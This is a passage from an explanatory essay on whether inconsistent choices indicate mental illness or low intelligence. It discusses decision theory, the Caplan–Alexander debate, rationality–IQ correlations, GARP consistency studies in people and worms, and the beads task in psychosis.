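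If his rule about the world were true, he would be right. He is much like Locke's madman, who reasoned correctly from the belief that he was a king. Suppose he learned that journals reject 70% of papers by worthy people and 90% of papers by worthless ones. The same rejection should then raise the probability he assigns to being worthless only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. A therapist might also ask whether everyone is either worthy or worthless.

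To explain how much odd behaviour could be coherent in this way, modellers often cite the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. It concerns decision rules for which no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, every such rule is the best one for a person with some set of prior beliefs. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible states of the world and that people may use a coin or dice to choose between options.

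The frightened woman's choice shows what the theorem covers. Here are her options, with a third one added:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | +10 | −200 |
| Stay in | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 5 for a useless charm, then go out | +5 | −205 |

Going out is best for anyone who thinks the chance of an attack is below one in 21, and staying in is best for anyone who thinks it is higher. But going out without the charm is 5 better than going out with it, whether or not there is an attack, so buying the charm is never the best choice, however likely someone thinks an attack is.

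The purchase makes sense only if we change the table. The buyer might believe that the charm keeps attackers away, or she might just like owning it. Modellers in psychiatry usually allow such changes, and some state the theorem too broadly. *What is value*, a 2012 paper by Karl Friston and colleagues, keeps the condition that no other rule is better across the board, but *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023) drops it and suggests that any behaviour is optimal under some prior belief. This is less wrong than it looks, because these modellers count preferences as a kind of prior belief. Moutoussis and colleagues make the claim about values instead, saying that any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some set of costs.

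Because a modeller has this much freedom, even a choice cycle does not prove incoherence. A modeller can suppose that the shopkeeper's customer who chose in a circle values cherries more when the alternative is an apple than when it is a pear. Some real preferences do depend on the alternatives, like those of the dinner guest who would not take the last apple. So an observer who calls the customer incoherent has to assume that her tastes do not depend on what else is on the shelf. This is usually a reasonable assumption about what she cares about, but watching her choose does not establish it.

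*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (2015) simulates alcohol abuse and pathological gambling as sound reasoning from a poor model of the world. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* recommends asking what a patient would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense. A therapist who finds such a belief has something definite to discuss with the patient.

### From a possible explanation to a particular patient

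A patient may not hold a belief even if it would explain their behaviour. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) demonstrates how researchers try to work backwards from choices to beliefs. Its simulated subject starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm. She can enter only one of these arms, because she can't get out again, but she can first go to the bottom of the maze, where a cue shows which arm to choose. Someone who wants the reward and doesn't know where it is should check the cue first.

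The researchers generate 128 rounds of choices. Their software then looks for the preferences, and the subject's degree of confidence in her plans, that best explain those choices. With real people, they would repeat this for each person and compare patients with healthy volunteers.

The method assumes that everyone chooses roughly optimally, given their own picture of the task. If a patient keeps skipping the cue, researchers using the method will infer that she cares little about the reward or has little confidence in her plans, not that she cares a great deal and reasons badly. They can compare this model with others, including models of habit, but a good fit is weak evidence that the patient is coherent, because the model already assumes coherence.

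Some patients surely do reason badly. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a 2014 review, gives drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. It says that odd beliefs can easily explain everything else, and calls this an "embarrassment of Bayesian riches". *Computational psychiatry*, a 2022 review, concedes that the theorem could seem to justify "just so" stories about people's choices.

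Another problem is that different beliefs and values can explain the same behaviour. *What is value* points out that more than one pair of beliefs and values can make the same rule optimal. The first two women in the table both stay at home, one because she dreads an attack so much and the other because she thinks it so likely. Someone who sees only that they stay at home can't tell which woman has which reason.

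New information might distinguish the three women. If convincing crime figures brought the second woman's estimate down to 1%, going out would be worth +7.9 to her, and she should go. The same figures would not change the first woman's decision, because she already believes them. The third woman would accept the figures and agree that the trip was worth the risk, but still not go. In practice, the second woman may distrust the figures, and any of the three may misreport what she thinks.

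It is hard to tell inability from indifference from a person's choices alone. In an example from Moutoussis and colleagues, one button delivers a piece of jellied eel four times out of ten and another six times out of ten. A man presses both equally often. He may know which button delivers more often but not care for jellied eel, or he may love it but be unable to work out the frequencies. His button presses fit both explanations, so Moutoussis and colleagues recommend asking people about their experience as well as watching what they choose.

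These measurements also have to give the same results when researchers repeat them, since a person's deeper beliefs presumably don't change much from week to week. On the web page of its Computational Psychiatry laboratory, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, where Dayan works, says that researchers are still grappling with this question.

Even if a perfect measurement confirmed that the first woman's dread of an attack is worth 1,000 to her, the mathematics would not show that it ought to be 200. Moutoussis and colleagues admit that nobody has a rigorous account of which values are healthy, and say that the point at which eccentric reasoning becomes a disorder is often a cultural judgement.

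### Illness or unusual preference

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz (1920–2012) argued that mental illness is a myth. He accepted that people behave strangely, but he thought that psychiatric diagnoses in general were moral judgements presented as medical ones. One of his comparisons was with a television viewer, who may be unhappy because the set is broken or because he dislikes the programme. Szasz thought that psychiatrists were treating a dislike of the programme as a fault in the set.

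In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Caplan (2006) restates this in terms of constraints and preferences, which economists use to explain what people buy. A man might not buy a car because he can't afford it, which is a constraint, or because he would rather spend the money on something else, which is a preference. Flu and paralysis are constraints because they reduce what a person can do. Caplan argues that most mental illnesses are extreme preferences that few people share or approve of. On this view, an alcoholic likes drink more than he likes his career or a stable family.

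Caplan also claims that people with mental disorders have coherent preferences, which are typically transitive and usually more definite than the average person's. He gives the example of antisocial personality disorder, in which a man considers only his own interests and has no need to balance them against anyone else's. But this description does not show what the man would choose if he were repeatedly offered the same options in pairs, which has to be tested in experiments on patients.

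Caplan proposes the gun-to-the-head test to separate preferences from constraints. If a threat would make a person behave differently, he was able to all along and preferred not to. If even a gun would change nothing, he very probably can't. A paralysed man will not walk at gunpoint, but most alcoholics would stop drinking. Caplan points out that much milder incentives also work. Many heavy users of drugs and alcohol stop for a moderate payment, and some psychiatric wards have reduced threats, violence and even delusional talk by paying patients in tokens they can exchange for snacks and magazines. He makes an exception for genuine hallucinations, which he regards as constraints.

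The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), compares two people who spend the week in bed, unable to concentrate. Alice has depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and Bob has flu. They behave alike and both wish they could work, yet on Caplan's account Alice has a preference and Bob has a constraint. Caplan replies in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020) that flu reduces both the desire and the ability to work. He has tried lifting weights with flu and found that he could lift less than usual.

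Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answers that being able to lift less weight is not why people mind having flu. He once had shingles without a visible rash and scratched himself constantly. He would have stopped at gunpoint, so Caplan's test would class his scratching as a mere preference. The test would also class a migraine sufferer's wish to stay in a dark room as a preference, since she would go to a noisy party if her life depended on it. This objection seems decisive against the test as a way to identify illness, because shingles is clearly an illness. In 2023 Alexander complained that Caplan had never answered it.

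He also argues that there is no sharp line between a preference and a constraint. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, a runner is worn out after five kilometres, and a demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another. He runs a sixth and a seventh, then another hundred metres when the demon also threatens his family, and then he collapses. It would be odd to say that he merely preferred not to run the first 7.1 kilometres and that a constraint began at exactly that point. Caplan accepts that there are grey areas but thinks they are small.

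Caplan's case is stronger on which beliefs count as delusions. The American diagnostic manual he quotes excludes beliefs that are ordinary in a person's culture, such as articles of religious faith. A man who thinks he is Jesus may get a diagnosis, while a man who thinks Jesus is the son of God will not. Neither belief has to contradict the man's other beliefs, so coherence can't be what separates them.

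The two men also disagree about how a threat affects a delusion. Alexander says he would deny that Greenland is in the northern hemisphere to escape a frightening treatment, but would still believe that it is. Caplan replies by repeating an argument about the mathematician John Nash, who had a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. Nash recalled thinking of himself as a godlike figure with secret ideas while behaving moderately enough to stay out of hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash had been unable to see himself in any other way, he would have expected to walk free whenever he liked and would have had no reason to humour psychiatrists.

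This argument works only if Nash's beliefs were consistent. He may have believed both that he was godlike and that a doctor could lock him up, in which case he was incoherent, and his caution around doctors is no evidence that he could have dropped the delusion. Caplan instead takes the contradiction to mean that Nash did not fully hold the grander belief. Nash's behaviour does not show which interpretation is right, and the same difficulty arises with the man who says that his brother is both dead and alive.

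The test is more useful for studying incoherence than for defining illness. An examiner who finds contradictions in someone's answers can offer the person money for consistent ones. If the contradictions disappear, the person was able to avoid them but hadn't been trying. If they remain, the person probably can't see or fix them, but the examiner still won't know whether the cause is low ability, a disorder or a missing fact.

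### Wanting not to want

Many patients dislike their own preferences. A drinker may want a drink and also want not to want it. Philosophers call the second want a second-order desire. Caplan accepts that such desires are common but denies that they turn a preference into a disease. Alexander thinks they matter a great deal. He uses "goals" for the wants a person endorses and "urges" for the ones she would rather not have, and he suggests that mental illness gives people strong urges that keep them from achieving their goals.

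He illustrates this with an imaginary drinker whose brain simply carries out whichever plan has the higher score. The numbers are invented, and he does not claim that human brains work exactly like this:

| | Staying sober | Drinking | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 200 | drinks |
| He takes a drug against craving and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | drinks |
| He adds therapy, a warning from his boss, a $20,000 pledge and a book on self-control | 190 | 180 | stays sober |
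| A friend dies and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | drinks |

In each row, he prefers whatever has the higher score at the time, and no row contains a cycle. He also never loses his goal of staying sober. Someone who saw only the last column might still think he can't make up his mind.

A man who wants a drink and also wants not to want it is probably not incoherent for that reason alone, because the first desire is about drink and the second is about himself. A person with shingles wants to scratch and wishes she didn't, and nobody would say she contradicts herself. The drinker's conflict doesn't clearly meet Worsnip's awareness test either. He may have known about both desires for years, and knowing about them does little to weaken either.

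A man with unwelcome urges to drink becomes incoherent when his judgements and intentions conflict. If he believes that he ought to stay sober tonight but doesn't intend to, he is mildly incoherent, like Worsnip's smoker. If he intends to stay sober, believes that he will drink if he goes to the pub, and still intends to go, he is plainly incoherent. The urges make such conflicts more likely, but he can have the urges, stay away from the pub and be quite consistent.

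Second-order desires are not a reliable sign of disorder either. Caplan guesses that most gay teenagers would take a pill to become straight, and asks whether that makes them sick. Alexander agrees that his distinction has awkward results here, and adds the case of someone of normal weight who hates her ordinary appetite because she wants to look like a model. He doubts that any definition of disease will avoid every such case. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, the economist Arnold Kling questions which want should have authority. A man with a hangover resolves never to get drunk again, but at the next party he would rather have another drink than keep the resolution. Kling sees no simple answer to whether the man should seek treatment.

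Caplan and Alexander could agree that a drinker's preferences are transitive and still disagree about whether he is ill. Caplan offers transitivity as a reason to treat the drinker like any other consumer with unpopular tastes. But clinical criteria for a disorder concern distress and impairment, and a man can lose his job, his family and his health through consistent choices.

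## Tests of consistency and intelligence in the general population

Only studies of patients can settle Caplan's claim that people with mental disorders have coherent preferences. It is easier to check whether people who contradict themselves have low intelligence, because researchers can give a few hundred ordinary people a test of consistency and a test of intelligence and see whether the same people do badly on both.

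Studies usually report the relationship between consistency and intelligence as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and at 1, it predicts the other score exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in scores on one test that goes along with variation in scores on the other, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

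### Clever people who reason badly

In 1993 the psychologist Keith Stanovich proposed the name dysrationalia for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He first classed it as a learning disability and included difficulty in judging whether one's beliefs are consistent. One of his examples was the chemist William Crookes, who discovered thallium and was repeatedly fooled by spiritualist mediums. Another was a survey of the Canadian branch of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, in which 44% of members believed in astrology.

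Dysrationalia is not a clinical diagnosis. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that Stanovich was labelling people whose beliefs he did not share, and Stanovich replied that he was criticizing how they had reached those beliefs. Neither example clearly shows incoherence. A Mensa member who believes in astrology and plans her week by it may be as consistent as Locke's madman who thought he was a king.

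If rationality and intelligence always went together, nobody could have dysrationalia. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West therefore measured how far the two come apart. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found some biases that abler people did tend to avoid. Later, Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, put the correlations for tasks in probability and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Their results look like this:

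| Task | The typical mistake | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Myside bias | Judging evidence in favour of one's own opinion | About 0 |
| Sunk costs | Carrying on with something because one has already paid for it | About 0 |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it | About 0 |
| Framing | Letting the wording of a choice change the answer | About 0 |
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Abler people do better |
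| Wason's four cards | Turning over the cards that the rule mentions | Abler people do better |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Misjudging what a piece of evidence shows | 0.20 to 0.35 |

The zeros for framing and anchoring are less relevant to incoherence than they look, because they come from experiments in which each participant saw only one version of the question. Suppose half the participants rate beef labelled "75% lean", and the other half rate the same beef labelled "25% fat". If the first group likes the beef better, the label has swayed people, but nobody has given two conflicting answers. The experiments show that the label sways clever people as much as others, but not that clever people would still give two different ratings if they saw both labels. On Worsnip's account, seeing both ought to prompt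 them to change one of the ratings.

The finding on myside bias is more secure, but myside bias is a different fault from incoherence. In one task, people listed arguments for and against their own position and tended to produce more in favour. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, report that the more intelligent participants' lists were just as lopsided. A person with a lopsided list may be unfair to the other side without contradicting herself.

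Errors on the Bayesian problems come closer to plain incoherence. In one problem, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the virus? The right answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones. The most common answer is 95%. Anyone who accepts the figures in the question and gives that answer holds inconsistent probabilities.

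Stanovich and West say that medical staff get this problem wrong too, and they attribute such errors partly to gaps in what people have learned. A nurse who answers 95% has all the facts about the virus, but perhaps nobody taught her how to combine a base rate with an error rate. Emma de Beston's jurors faced a similar difficulty in judging her answer about the groats, because a person can fail a sum for lack of practice.

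Most of these studies also used university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, which tends to weaken any correlation. Stanovich himself mentions this limitation in the Orbiter interview *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* He also discusses the bias blind spot there, and says that more intelligent students were no less prone to seeing biases in others but not in themselves.

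### Whether a rationality test is an intelligence test

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which has 20 subtests. A short form has 11 subtests and takes most people less than two hours, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of their book about the test. Four of the 11 measure beliefs that interfere with good thinking, so a low total score can reflect superstition as well as inconsistency.

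In a review of the book, Ritchie (2017) argues that the test largely measures what intelligence tests already measure. The full CART correlated 0.695 with a short set of verbal tests (analogies, antonyms and vocabulary), which therefore account for nearly half of the variation in CART scores. Ritchie expects that a fuller intelligence test would account for more. The correlation is much higher than the "small-to-medium" one that Makay (2019), in another review, attributes to Stanovich's earlier work.

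The two figures are compatible, because a single task is a noisy measure and a total of 20 tasks is much less so. Suppose that each of 20 equally weighted subtests correlates 0.3 with intelligence and 0.15 with each of the others. These numbers are invented, but they are in the range that Stanovich and West report for single tasks. The correlation of the total with intelligence is then

(20 × 0.3) ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) = 6 ÷ √77 ≈ 0.68.

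So Stanovich can be right that intelligence barely predicts how someone will do on one puzzle, while Ritchie is right that it predicts performance on a whole battery quite well. The single-puzzle figure is the relevant one when judging someone by a single contradiction.

A study with a wider range of people found a result in between. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 participants Wason's cards, problems like the one about Linda the bank teller, and two tests of whether people ignore base rates. They then estimated what the rationality tests had in common, using a statistical method that leaves out the noise in each test. This common factor correlated 0.54 with general intelligence, although some of the tests were only weakly related to that factor.

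Burgoyne and colleagues also measured attention control, the ability to stay focused on a task despite distractions. In one test, an asterisk flickers on the screen and the participant has to look away from it. Attention control correlated 0.49 with rationality, and it fully explained why people with better working memory did better on the rationality tests. This fits the suggestion that people sometimes keep clashing beliefs because they can't hold both in mind long enough to compare them. But tiredness or worry can also weaken attention, so missing a clash for this reason would not necessarily mean lasting low ability.

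Some mistakes seem to come from not checking. In the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short sums, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, but the bat would then cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20, which contradicts the question. The correct answer is 5p. Stanovich and West point out that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, though they can surely do the arithmetic. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that the test still predicted performance on bias tasks after they had allowed for intelligence. They think the test measures a reluctance to make an effort, which intelligence tests do not measure.

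More intelligent people may not need to check their answers. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) describes problems in which statistics support one answer and a stereotype supports another. Even under a deadline, high-capacity reasoners did better when they had to judge by the statistics, and low-capacity reasoners did better when they had to judge by what they believed. A person who gives consistent answers may therefore be relying on good habits learned long ago, without making any special effort to be consistent.

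### Cycles in choices between flats

Unlike all of these tasks, preferences have no right answers, so an observer can check only whether the choices are consistent with one another. Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, looked for choice cycles among 209 people in Poland, each of whom made 26 choices on behalf of an imaginary friend. Half chose between flats, which the friend had scored from 0 to 100 on rent, location and neighbourhood. The other half saw the same scores without knowing what they described. Seven sets of three choices could each form a cycle.

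About half of the participants (52%) had no cycles. Someone choosing at random would avoid a cycle in any given set three times out of four, so they would avoid cycles in all seven sets about 13% of the time and in about five sets on average. Nearly all participants had five, six or seven sets without cycles, and those with five did no better than chance.

Participants who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test had fewer cycles, but only when the options were abstract. Among those who chose between flats, there was no such link. Three of the options suggest why:

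| | Rent | Location | Neighbourhood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 90 | 20 | 40 | 150 |
| Flat B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Flat C | 70 | 30 | 60 | 160 |

A person might choose flat A over flat B for its excellent rent, B over C because B has no weak point, and C over A because C has the higher total score. Each reason is sensible, but together the choices make a cycle. Of the participants who followed no single rule, 30% avoided every cycle, compared with 66% of those who went by the total score. Yet among participants choosing flats, those who switched rules did about as well on the Cognitive Reflection Test as those who added up the scores. Sleboda and Sokolowska suggest that they switched to avoid uncomfortable trade-offs, as when a cheap flat is in a bad place.

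This study provides little evidence about people of low ability. Nearly two thirds of the participants had a master's degree, and the researchers excluded the six people with the most cycles before testing for the link.

### How GARP catches a shopper out

Counting cycles is a blunt way to measure consistency. Economists can learn more from someone who spends a fixed sum while the prices change. Suppose that a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit on each of two days:

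| | Apple | Orange | She buys | She pays | The other day's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges | $8 | $7 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges | $8 | $7 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a dollar left for another apple. She chose 2 apples and 3 oranges over those 4 apples and 2 oranges, so if she prefers more fruit to less, she must like Monday's basket better than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket plus an extra orange and didn't, so she must also like Tuesday's basket better than Monday's.

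The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out conflicts of this kind, whether between two purchases or across a chain of several. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if one stable set of preferences, in which more is always better, could explain them all. Unlike a school test, GARP doesn't require any particular answer. The shopper can prefer oranges or apples, as long as her tastes stay the same.

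Afriat also proposed a way to measure how badly someone fails. In the example, each conflict depends on the other basket being a dollar cheaper. If we ignore savings of up to a dollar in eight, neither purchase shows that she prefers one basket to the other, and the conflict disappears. The smallest allowance that removes every conflict is 12.5% of her budget, so her Afriat index is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. Someone who satisfies GARP scores 1.

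The dollar also shows how GARP is related to the money pump. If the two sets of prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it costs $7 and sell it to her when she will pay $8. He would make $2 out of every $16 she spent.

However, there may be nothing wrong with her thinking. If she still had oranges from Monday, it made sense to buy more apples on Tuesday. Applying GARP assumes that the same person made both purchases in the same situation, which an observer can't check from the receipts alone.

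### Dutch households and Chinese supermarkets

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave an online test to 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The price of a point differed between the accounts and changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant for it in euros.

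The average Afriat index was 0.881. People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than people with more, people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes, and women 2.4 points lower than men. The gap was largest for age, with older people scoring 5.1 points lower than young people, although they had been handling money for much longer.

These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. Choi and colleagues' figures for wealth imply that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary around the average, is about 0.13. The education gap is about a fifth of that, so many people with little schooling were more consistent than many graduates.

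Choi and colleagues could not use a full IQ test, so they tried a short version of Raven's Matrices, a pattern-completion test, but the scores hardly varied. Among the 467 participants who also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, the correlation between their scores on that test and the Afriat index was 0.193, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the index.

When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, the household had 15 to 19% more wealth, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and occupation. The figure changed little when they also accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. They conclude that the test measures a decision-making ability that matters well beyond the experiment.

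If so, people who are consistent in an experiment should be consistent in shops too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used two years of till records to see how much meat and vegetables each customer bought every month and at what prices. The same customers also made 22 choices much like the Dutch ones. The average index was almost identical in the two settings, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but the correlation between customers' scores in the two settings was close to zero. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

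They also checked which customers' choices looked more like the pursuit of stable preferences than like random variation. In the experiment, 77% of the customers met this standard, but only 23% did in the supermarket. Those who met it in the experiment were no more likely than the others to meet it in the supermarket.

Part of the explanation is that supermarket purchases are a poor test of consistency. Tastes change with the season, and these customers bought relatively more vegetables in spring. The researchers also had to infer each customer's budget from the receipts. Customers' consistency in 2018 and 2019 correlated only 0.11 with their consistency in 2020 and 2021, and a measure this unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything else. This could easily hide a weak link, but with more than a thousand customers, a strong one would probably still have shown.

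Chen and colleagues then gave 302 other customers three tasks in one session. The customers divided tokens between two risky accounts and between themselves and a stranger, and spent money on ham and tomatoes. The correlations between consistency in the different tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Some of this correlation may come from how people used the screen. Some customers tended to pick an option near the middle when the prices in the risky task were similar. Of these customers, 45% did the same in the task with the stranger, compared with 20% of the others.

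The supermarket results make it hard to believe that the Dutch experiment measured a general ability to make decisions. Both studies fit a narrower interpretation, that people who are careful with unfamiliar financial choices on a screen may also be careful with mortgages and savings, and that this has little to do with how they buy food. The more consistent Dutch households were more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law rewards. The more consistent supermarket customers shopped more often.

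In the Chinese study, scores on seven of Raven's puzzles did not significantly predict the Afriat index in the experiment or in the supermarket. They did predict a stricter measure, which also counts it as a mistake to put more points in the more expensive account. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay out, doing so wastes money, but it isn't necessarily inconsistent. A person who puts everything in the left-hand account every time, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP perfectly, so the Afriat index can't distinguish someone who avoids thinking in this way from someone who thinks hard about every round. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put everything in the same account almost every time.

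### A worm that satisfies GARP

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested whether its food choices satisfy GARP. They held each worm in a tiny channel at the border between two streams of bacteria, so that it could swing its head from one to the other. Worms grow fast on the bacteria in one stream and less well on those in the other. Electrodes recorded each contraction of the worm's throat.

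The researchers treated the worms' swallowing contractions as a budget. A worm gets less food per swallow when the bacteria are diluted, so dilution raised a food's price. The worms ate less of a food when its price went up, and they used most of their swallows on the poorer food if the better one was dilute enough. Their choices never violated GARP across seven combinations of prices and budgets.

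Each worm faced only one of the seven combinations, for 12 minutes, so Katzen and colleagues applied GARP to averages across worms rather than to any single worm's choices. An average over a dozen worms varies less than one worm's behaviour. The test was also easy to pass, since random choices across the seven combinations would have satisfied GARP 87% of the time.

The shopper with $8 shows why a narrow range of choices makes consistency easy. Her purchases conflict only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on oranges when oranges are expensive, and more than two thirds on apples when apples are expensive. If she divided her money at random each day, the probability of both would be 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so she would look perfectly consistent eight times out of nine. If the prices had stayed the same and only her budget had changed, her purchases could not have conflicted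 as long as she spent all her money.

The test is harder to pass by chance when there are more choices and prices vary more. Katzen and colleagues tested worms on seven combinations and used the results to predict how they would probably choose from a standard set of 11, on which random choices pass only 6% of the time. They estimated a chance of at least 98% that the worms' average choices would pass. This is a prediction, but it makes luck a less likely explanation for the worms' consistency. In the Chinese experiment, which had 22 rounds, fewer than 2% of simulated random choosers had an Afriat index above 0.9.

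Worms are not consistent about everything. Katzen and colleagues mention earlier work in which worms choosing between pairs of smells violated transitivity a considerable number of times. The food experiment could not have revealed an intransitive cycle without also revealing two choices that conflict directly, because any violation of GARP with only two goods includes such a pair. The same is true of the Dutch experiment, which had two accounts.

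Katzen and colleagues claim that the worm's choices are consistent, not that they result from reasoning. A simple mechanism that turns the head towards the stronger smell may be enough to produce this consistency. So a person's consistency in a simple setting is very weak evidence of intelligence. For example, if a man buys the same breakfast at the same price every day, those choices can't reveal any inconsistency.

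### From a correlation to one person

Suppose an examiner knows only that a woman is two standard deviations below average on some test of consistency or rationality, which puts her in the bottom 2 or 3%. The examiner can roughly predict her IQ from the correlations in this research. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so with a correlation of *r* the best guess is 100 − 30*r*. This calculation assumes that both scores follow a bell curve and treats each measure of ability as an IQ test.

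| Correlation | Where it comes from | Best guess at her IQ | Range that covers 95% of such people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Myside bias | 100 | 71 to 129 |
| 0.193 | Afriat index, Choi and colleagues | 94 | 65 to 123 |
| 0.35 | The highest of Stanovich and West's single-task figures | 90 | 62 to 117 |
| 0.54 | Common factor, Burgoyne and colleagues | 84 | 59 to 109 |
| 0.695 | Full CART, Ritchie | 79 | 58 to 100 |

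The examiner can be fairly confident that the woman's intelligence is below average after a whole battery of tests, but knows hardly more than before after 25 rounds of dividing points between accounts. Her intelligence could still be anywhere from the range of intellectual disability to well above average. The figure of 0.54 also overstates how much the examiner can learn from her answers, because it describes scores with measurement error removed, which can't be done for one person.

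Predicting consistency from IQ is just as imprecise. With a correlation of 0.193, more than a third of people with an IQ of 70 would be more consistent than the average person. Even with a correlation of 0.54, about one in ten would be more rational than average. These figures are extrapolations, since few of the studies probably included many people with such low scores.

A correlation also does not show why the two scores go together. Schooling might improve both, or poor attention might lower both. People who find tests tedious may do badly on every test. In the Chinese experiment, the average index rose from 0.967 in the first half of the rounds to 0.981 in the second, so some of the early inconsistency came from unfamiliarity with the task. An intelligence test would be a better way for an examiner to find out whether the woman has low intelligence.

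## Reasoning and choice in people with psychosis or autism

To find out whether contradictions are a sign of mental disorder, researchers compare people who have a diagnosis with people who don't. But people with schizophrenia score lower on intelligence tests on average, so if they also do worse on a reasoning task, the cause may be the disorder, lower ability or both. Researchers therefore choose a comparison group with similar intelligence scores, or estimate statistically how much of the difference would remain if the scores were equal.

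Most of this research concerns psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Someone with psychosis may have delusions, such as a conviction that the neighbours are poisoning the water, or hallucinations, such as voices that nobody else hears. Schizophrenia is the best-known disorder that involves psychosis.

### How the beads task works

In the beads task, a researcher shows the participant two jars. One contains 60 blue beads and 40 red, and the other 40 blue and 60 red. The researcher hides the jars, draws beads one at a time from one of them, and puts each bead back. The participant can say which jar the beads are coming from whenever she likes. If she decides after very few beads, usually one or two, psychologists call it jumping to conclusions.

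Bayes's rule gives the confidence she should have at each point. Before the first draw, the jars are equally likely. A blue bead has a 60% chance of coming up if the jar is the mainly blue one and a 40% chance if it is the other. After one blue bead, the probability that the jar is mainly blue is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60.

If the second bead is also blue, she repeats the calculation starting from 60%:

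(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.69.

A red bead cancels a blue one, so to be at least 90% sure, she has to see six more beads of one colour than of the other.

A woman who names the blue jar after one blue bead has little evidence, but she has not contradicted herself. She may think the jar is only 60% likely to be the blue one and be content with that. One more bead would not improve her chances, because if it is blue she will give the same answer, and if it is red she will be back at 50%. Two more beads would raise her chance of being right from 60% to about 65%, and with 20 random beads it would be about 81%. Someone who finds the task tedious could reasonably decide not to wait. She would be incoherent if she accepted the proportions in the jars and still said, after one bead, that she was certain.

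Some researchers ask participants for probabilities instead of a decision, which comes closer to testing coherence. Romero-Ferreiro, Susi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia*, found that patients' estimates were further from the Bayesian values than healthy people's, especially with 60:40 jars. But a wrong estimate may only mean that nobody has taught the patient the calculation, as with the medical staff who misjudge what a positive test shows.

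### How much of the haste is low IQ

In *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021) gave the task to 817 people with a first episode of psychosis and 1,294 people from the general population, in five European countries and Brazil. Each participant did one round with 60:40 jars and could see up to 20 beads. Everyone also took a short IQ test that covered general knowledge, arithmetic, building patterns from blocks, and quickly matching symbols to digits.

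After the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and country, the patients asked for 1.4 fewer beads than the controls. Their IQ scores were also 16.7 points lower, and each additional IQ point went with about 0.06 more beads. When the researchers also allowed for IQ, the gap fell from 1.4 beads to 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. IQ therefore accounted statistically for 1.1 of the 1.4 beads, or 79% of the difference.

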